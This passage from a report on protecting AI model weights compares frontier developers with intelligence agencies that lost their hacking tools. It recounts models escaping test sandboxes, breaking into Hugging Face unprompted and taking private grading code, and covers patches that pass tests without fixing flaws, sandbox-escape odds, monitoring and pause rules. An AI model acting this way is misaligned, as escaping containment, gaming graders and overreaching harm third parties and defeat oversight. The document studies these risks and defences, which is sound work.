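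A more embarrassing lapse came just before the effort began, when outsiders found a draft announcement of Mythos Preview in Anthropic's publishing system, which made uploaded files public unless somebody changed a setting. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that the company had to confirm the model's existence and bring forward its launch. No weights leaked, so the incident is weak evidence about how Anthropic guarded them. It does resemble the exposure of Gamma's support server, because in both cases nobody had thought hard about what a convenient system was exposing.

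Security seems to have come second at Anthropic until its leaders saw that a model was valuable enough for a state to steal. They then gave up something valuable to catch up. This fits the authority view quite well. Once the security team could set the priorities, repairs that had waited for years took a few months. At the NSA, an official had a ranked list of risks for a year before he had the authority to act on it. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic is a much smaller and younger organisation with fewer forgotten networks.

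It also rests on the company's own account. The NSA, too, had reported repairs as complete that auditors then found unfinished. Nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of its exit criteria. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, may demand an outside review of its risk reports but had not done so by August.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests because an outside company running the tests had left an internet connection open. Anthropic said the hardening work had overlooked such tests, especially those run by third parties. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October, testers used flaws in other companies' products to reach Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service where its staff do much of their work. Although these messages aren't model weights, they may contain research ideas, gossip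 about unhappy staff, and some passwords.

The April effort could also be a one-off reaction to alarming news about one model. It is unclear whether its effects will last after the engineers return to their products. The NSA cut its number of privileged users in July 2013, but the number later rose again.

### Contractors who used a model without stealing it

While Anthropic was strengthening its own network, contractors found a way to use its most closely held model, Mythos Preview, which it had given only to selected organisations because the model was skilled at hacking. The contractors rated and tested Anthropic's models for companies that label its data. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few of them had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key for sending requests to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon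 filters off* reports that this access was available for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors took no weights or customer data and didn't get into the company's core network. They could query the model, but only until Anthropic cut them off. With a copy of the weights, they could have kept using it indefinitely and trained away its safeguards. An offensive unit can seldom cut off access this way, because anyone who can use an exploit can usually copy it.

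The incident otherwise resembles those involving the NSA's insiders, in that outsiders raised the alarm and the people responsible worked for another company. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through such suppliers, and the suppliers vetted them. If each of those people had the 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing trouble that I assumed for offensive units, about 50 would cause trouble every year.

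 Vetting alone can't prevent abuse on that scale, so Anthropic needs records of what these people do.

For eleven months, a setting meant for internal use switched off, for all of this traffic, the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons. It also stopped the system from logging what the filters would have caught. Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could search them afterwards, and it found no clearly concerning misuse. The CIA had no such record to search after Schulte's theft. But Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

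### Hiring former spies

AI companies have begun to recruit from US intelligence agencies to protect themselves against foreign spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Paul Nakasone, the former head of the NSA, had already joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

This approach assumes that skill at stealing secrets carries over to protecting them, and the agencies' own record gives that assumption little support. The CIA and the NSA employed thousands of people who knew how spies steal secrets, yet both lost control of their hacking tools. A company that hires a few of those people gets their knowledge without the agencies' guards, clearances or power to prosecute. An intelligence background also doesn't guarantee loyalty, since Peter Williams had worked for Australia's equivalent of the NSA.

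The bet is more reasonable if the recruits have the right experience. Someone who has hacked foreign networks can advise on keeping outsiders out, as Joyce did. Someone who has persuaded foreign officials to hand over secrets knows which employees a rival service would approach and what it would offer. That is useful to a developer whose researchers are well paid but may have debts, grudges or relatives abroad. Investigators may be the most useful, since the FBI caught Williams after his own company's inquiry had cleared the network.

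Recruits' influence also depends on their position. A former CIA officer who writes advice for the head of research can be ignored as easily as the NSA's testers were. One who can suspend a researcher's access is more useful, even with less experience. A director such as Nakasone can ask the chief executive awkward questions, but a board that meets a few times a year won't notice who still has an old password.

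### Weights compared with exploits

Weights are much larger than exploits, which helps the defender. A collection of exploits fits on a USB stick, whereas Anthropic's weights take up several terabytes. Suppose a model fills 2 terabytes and a thief can send out 1 megabyte a second without being noticed. Copying the model would take 23 days, while copying a one-megabyte exploit would take one second. In 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outbound data preliminary. It hoped eventually to make them tight enough that it would probably catch a thief before the copy was complete.

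The limits only slow a theft, so the developer has to use the extra time to detect and stop it. Mandiant's median espionage case went unnoticed for 122 days, long enough to send out those 2 terabytes five times. A thief can also shrink the weights by rounding the numbers. A copy a quarter of the original size would lose some quality but take only six days to send. The developer can't block all outbound traffic from the machines that serve customers, because those machines have to send out the model's answers.

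A 2-terabyte portable drive avoids the limits and fits in a pocket. A researcher in an office would first have to get the weights out of a data centre, but some people already work beside the machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude through their cloud services, so Anthropic has to rely partly on how well those companies supervise their staff.

The number of users matters less for weights than for exploits. An offensive unit risks losing an exploit every time it sends one to a target, but millions of people can use a model without receiving its weights. The closest equivalent to capturing an exploit in use is distillation, in which a rival trains another model to imitate the first one's answers. Anthropic thinks about 10,000 transcripts could be enough for a useful result. The rival gets an imitation rather than a copy, so the developer loses less than an offensive unit does when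 a target records its exploit. The number of researchers, engineers and automated accounts that can reach the weights themselves matters more, but no developer publishes it.

Exploits and model weights also lose value in different ways. A fix can make an exploit useless against targets that install it, but nobody can issue a fix for stolen weights, which will run for as long as the thief has suitable computers. Stolen weights lose value as better models appear. If their value halves every six months, a developer that took 321 days to notice a theft, as the CIA did, would find out after the model had lost 70 per cent of its value, and the thief could already have used it when it was most valuable.

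A stolen model may remain dangerous after it has lost its commercial value, because a thief with a year-old model could still attack anyone who hasn't installed the latest fixes. A model that can find software flaws can supply new exploits, so stealing one gives the thief a way to make exploits, not just a set of existing ones. *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed exploit has dropped from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours.

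### Would anyone hear about a theft?

The known leaks of model weights came to light because someone wanted to share them. In early 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began giving it to approved researchers. A year later, a compressed copy of an older model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed a customer's employee. Both leaks involved people outside the developer who had legitimate copies, and neither model was especially dangerous.

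A state that stole a leading model would have good reason to keep quiet, as would an employee who sold one. The public might not know the model existed. Anthropic's August report mentions an internal model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that the company doesn't plan to release. Mowshowitz argues that its theft would be extremely bad. Keeping a model off the market prevents customers from misusing it but doesn't protect its weights from theft.

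Developers that do notice a theft may soon have less freedom to hide it. A policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) counts the unauthorised removal of weights as a "Critical Safety Incident". Anthropic also filed in October to go public, which would bring it under the disclosure rule for listed companies. But both Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish because they worry about trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting described in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). The worry is legitimate, but the public learned about the NSA's unlocked racks only because its auditors' findings eventually came out.

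### Which lessons transfer

The NSA's trouble counting its privileged users is the problem that applies most directly to AI developers. A developer should know how many people and automated accounts can access its weights, and someone outside the research teams should recount them every few months. AI agents make this more urgent, because one employee can start dozens of them in an afternoon, each with some of that employee's access.

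Another lesson from Trenchant's inquiry is that nobody who could have copied a developer's weights should investigate a suspected theft or be able to alter the logs. That may rule out the most senior technical staff, so it is better to choose an outside investigator in advance.

The decoy test suggested earlier for offensive units may work better for weights than for exploits. An expert can often tell whether an exploit is real by reading it, but nobody can tell whether a model is good by looking at its few trillion numbers, so a worthless file of the right size would work as a decoy. If copying the file takes 23 days, a security team that needs a month to notice the attempt fails the test.

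The CIA task force's advice to prepare for a leak applies least well to AI developers. FireEye could publish rules for detecting its stolen tools because thieves would have to use them on other people's computers. A stolen model runs on the thief's own machines, where no scanner will find it, and the developer can't withdraw it. The developer can still warn the government, tighten its security and help others fix the flaws that the model is likely to find. With so few remedies after a theft, a developer has more reason than an offensive unit to accept the delays that prevention imposes on its researchers. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the AI companies could do much more and that the government should require it. As with stolen exploits, outsiders would suffer much of the harm.

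## Can a developer's own hacking models protect it?

The leading AI developers have models that can find and exploit software flaws, and they usually have each new one before anyone else. This gives the carry-over view a new form, in which a developer uses every model to look for flaws in its own systems before outsiders get one as good. It also weakens one argument for crowding out. A spy agency that wants to test its own network has to take hackers off operations, while a developer can run more copies of a model.

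Such testing helps only as part of a loop in which somebody finds a suspected flaw, confirms that it is real, fixes it, and checks that the fix works and has broken nothing else. For example, a tester might notice that a program crashes when a user types a very long name. Somebody then has to work out whether an attacker could use the crash to take control or only to annoy people. The fix might be to limit the length of names, and the check would be to try long entries everywhere else the program accepts them.

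Models have sped up the first step, finding flaws, the most. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026.

### What the models have found

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's report on the programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that by late May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, and its team thought the model raised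 fewer false alarms than human testers do. The model's skill isn't limited to reading code, since it was also the first to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's multi-step simulated attacks.

Since developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic has also had its models look for weaknesses in the sandboxes it uses for training and testing, which are sealed computing environments where a model can run programs without reaching anything else. In August 2026 it was having unreleased models try to escape from the software that keeps virtual machines apart as well. Its account doesn't include how many weaknesses the models found or how quickly staff repaired them. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment around its frontier training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

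Models suit this work because it takes a great many attempts. Suppose a model has a 1 in 5,000 chance of escaping from a sandbox in any one run. A hundred trial runs would reveal the weakness only about 2 per cent of the time. But developers run security evaluations many thousands of times, and over 10,000 runs the chance of at least one escape is:

1 − 0.9998^10,000 = about 86 per cent

A developer would need about 15,000 trial runs, more than any human red team could manage, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the escape first.

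### Finding outruns fixing

The later steps of the loop have not kept up. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) shows the status on 2 November of the flaws its models found in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
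| Known to be patched | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck found even fewer fixes in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, which marked only 217 as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 findings to maintainers. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months, while the number of suspected flaws rose by nearly 12,000.

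VulnCheck's criticism is partly right. The ledger seems to lag behind the dashboard, perhaps because Anthropic reveals the details of a finding only after giving maintainers time to fix it. The reviewer had noticed the mismatch in September, when the dashboard counted 421 patches and the ledger 202. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) lists several such discrepancies. By the dashboard's count, maintainers made 208 fixes in those two months rather than 15.

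Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of the company's own findings, whereas VulnCheck treats the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic delayed disclosing them. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public figures leave out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products.

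Even so, maintainers had patched only 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them, or 4 per cent by VulnCheck's count. Confirming flaws is slow because people do it. In October Anthropic said it had reviewed about 6,000 of 29,000 suspected flaws and lacked the staff to go faster. It has since passed more of the work to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 weren't security flaws and six more were of low severity. The outside firms' confirmation rate was much higher, at 94 per cent, but it includes real bugs that the maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

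Fixing flaws also takes time. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Models can write patches, but somebody has to check them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behavior. Both models had a low success rate. They often blocked some routes and left others open, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Newer models may do better, and six difficult flaws aren't a fair sample of routine repairs. But an incomplete patch can be worse than none if the software's owner assumes the flaw is fixed.

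The open-source figures exaggerate the problem a developer faces in its own systems, because a company can order its engineers to make a repair, whereas Anthropic can only ask open-source volunteers. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's scanning tool, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, which Anthropic attributes largely to companies fixing their own code. However, a developer's systems also contain a lot of open-source code that other people have to repair.

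In the earlier formula for unrepaired weaknesses, N × (1 − f × r), the benefit of finding more weaknesses depends on r, the share of those found that the owner repairs. Suppose a better model raises f, the share of weaknesses found, from 60 to 95 per cent. If the owner repairs only 12 per cent of those found, as with the open-source flaws, the number left unrepaired out of every 100 falls from 93 to 89. If the owner repairs 80 per cent, it falls from 52 to 24. A developer therefore gets most of the benefit of a better attacker only if somebody can make its staff do the repairs.

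The backlog creates a new secret to protect. A developer that searches for flaws only to get them fixed still ends up with something very like an offensive unit's stockpile. F5's intruders took information about flaws the company was still fixing, and Anthropic holds details of thousands of such flaws in other people's software. Until Anthropic can safely publish a finding, the ledger shows little more than a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full report. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but anyone can later use it to check that the published report matches. The full reports are still on computers at Anthropic, at six outside security firms and with hundreds of software projects.

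### The test on classified systems

In 2026 American intelligence agencies tried Mythos on some of their most secret networks. Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA's director, General Rudd, told a Senate hearing on 11 June that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks.

The Associated Press later published a more cautious account from an unnamed American official, which SecurityWeek ran as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but hadn't necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

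The agencies were testing their own defences, as The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) explains, but social media users turned Warner's remark into a false claim that an AI had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, wrote that it would be a mistake to take the words literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*.

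If Warner's version is accurate, it counts against the view that offensive skill carries over to protecting one's own secrets, because the NSA's hackers could have attacked these networks years earlier and had the weaknesses repaired. But "our classified systems" presumably covers networks belonging to many agencies, most of which have no elite hackers. It also matters whether the testers started from outside or with an account on the network, as an insider would.

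The official's version implies much less. Every large network has flaws, and even the careful defender in the earlier example left five of every 100 unfixed. If a model finds a few of those in hours, that shows how fast it can search, but not that the owner was careless.

Neither man was neutral. Warner was repeating what someone had told him while arguing for compulsory testing of new models, and the official may have wanted to play down an embarrassing result. The narrower version is safer to rely on, and even it suggests that models could make insiders more dangerous. Joshua Schulte needed considerable skill to get at the CIA's backups, and an insider with a capable model might need much less.

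The agencies deserve credit for running the test, which is what anyone who thinks offensive skill carries over to defense would recommend. But the public doesn't know whether they fixed what Mythos found, and the NSA's trouble with the two-person rule is a reason not to assume they fixed it quickly. The agencies could repeat the test after six months and count how many of the old findings still turn up.

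In April the NSA was using Mythos while CISA, which helps protect civilian agencies' networks, had no access, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By June CISA was testing the model too.

### OpenAI's models break into OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure. They also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which nobody had told them to target. Some of them retrieved the private code that OpenAI used to grade the tests. METR, which investigated the incident, concluded that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to learn how the tests were scored.

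These agents were much like insiders. They had legitimate work on the company's computers, were already past its outer defences, and tried to get something they weren't supposed to have. Their skill made the problem worse, as Schulte's did at the CIA.

Most of the measures in OpenAI's response would have been familiar to the CIA's task force. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for risky work, fewer standing privileges, the removal of potentially vulnerable shared services, and better collection of security logs. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, previously concentrated on the work it thought riskiest, to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers.

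The new rules also give staff authority to stop work. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Researchers therefore have to justify carrying on, which is better than making security staff justify an interruption. The arrangement would be stronger if someone outside the company could check how often the teams pause.

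These changes didn't solve the problem at once. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company's lesson from July was that isolated environments alone can't contain highly capable models. The September episode would be evidence against the claim that attack skill supplies the means of protection if OpenAI's own models had already tested the route used and found nothing wrong. But in August the company was still moving work into its new environments, so that testing may not have been finished.

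OpenAI nonetheless expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A developer that relies on this has to trust the model that does the testing. A model that mainly pursues a high score might find a way out of a sandbox and not report it. Anthropic's guidance partly addresses this risk by advising its outside evaluators to have a model try to escape before the real tests begin, tell it to stop and report if it succeeds, and supervise it closely, ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

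Human outsiders can help too. In November OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would work alongside its staff, using OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's systems. Outsiders may notice things that OpenAI's employees no longer see, but they also increase the number of people with access.

### Software flaws and decisions about people

However thoroughly a model probes its owner's sandboxes, it won't find a mistake on a contractor's network. In Anthropic's July incidents, for example, an outside tester had left an internet connection open. Kovacs reports that similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta all involved tests by one company, Irregular. Anthropic could have caught the mistake by requiring contractors to check their connections before each test, and it now asks them to do so.

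Similarly, a hacking model could have helped prevent only some of the earlier thefts. A model that scanned F5's network could have spotted the exposed device, and one that scanned Hacking Team's could have spotted the backups on the wrong network. The CIA's developers already knew about their shared password, so reporting it again would have added little. The NSA's unlocked server racks were a physical security problem rather than a software one. At Trenchant, Peter Williams copied files he had permission to open, so a search for flaws would have found nothing to fix.

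Models can still help detect insider threats, because they can read far more logs than people can. A model might notice that a manager had copied code he never worked on, or that a contractor's account was still active months after the project ended. But somebody then has to question the manager or close the account. Anthropic found that its staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, and so left the environments in use longer.

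A developer's lead in finding flaws is also temporary. More than 100 security experts and executives told the US government in June that Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme into three tiers of access in October. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window" that may soon close. Once thieves have equally good models, the developer will have to repair its flaws faster than the thieves can find them, but a rule that only 20 people may open the weights works equally well whichever side has the better model.

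As a rough illustration, suppose outsiders have a 40 per cent chance of stealing a developer's weights through software flaws within five years, and 200 people have access, each with the 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing a loss assumed earlier. The chance of at least one theft in that period is then about 78 per cent. A model that removed every software flaw would lower this to 63 per cent. Cutting access to 20 people, without fixing any flaws, would lower it to 46 per cent.
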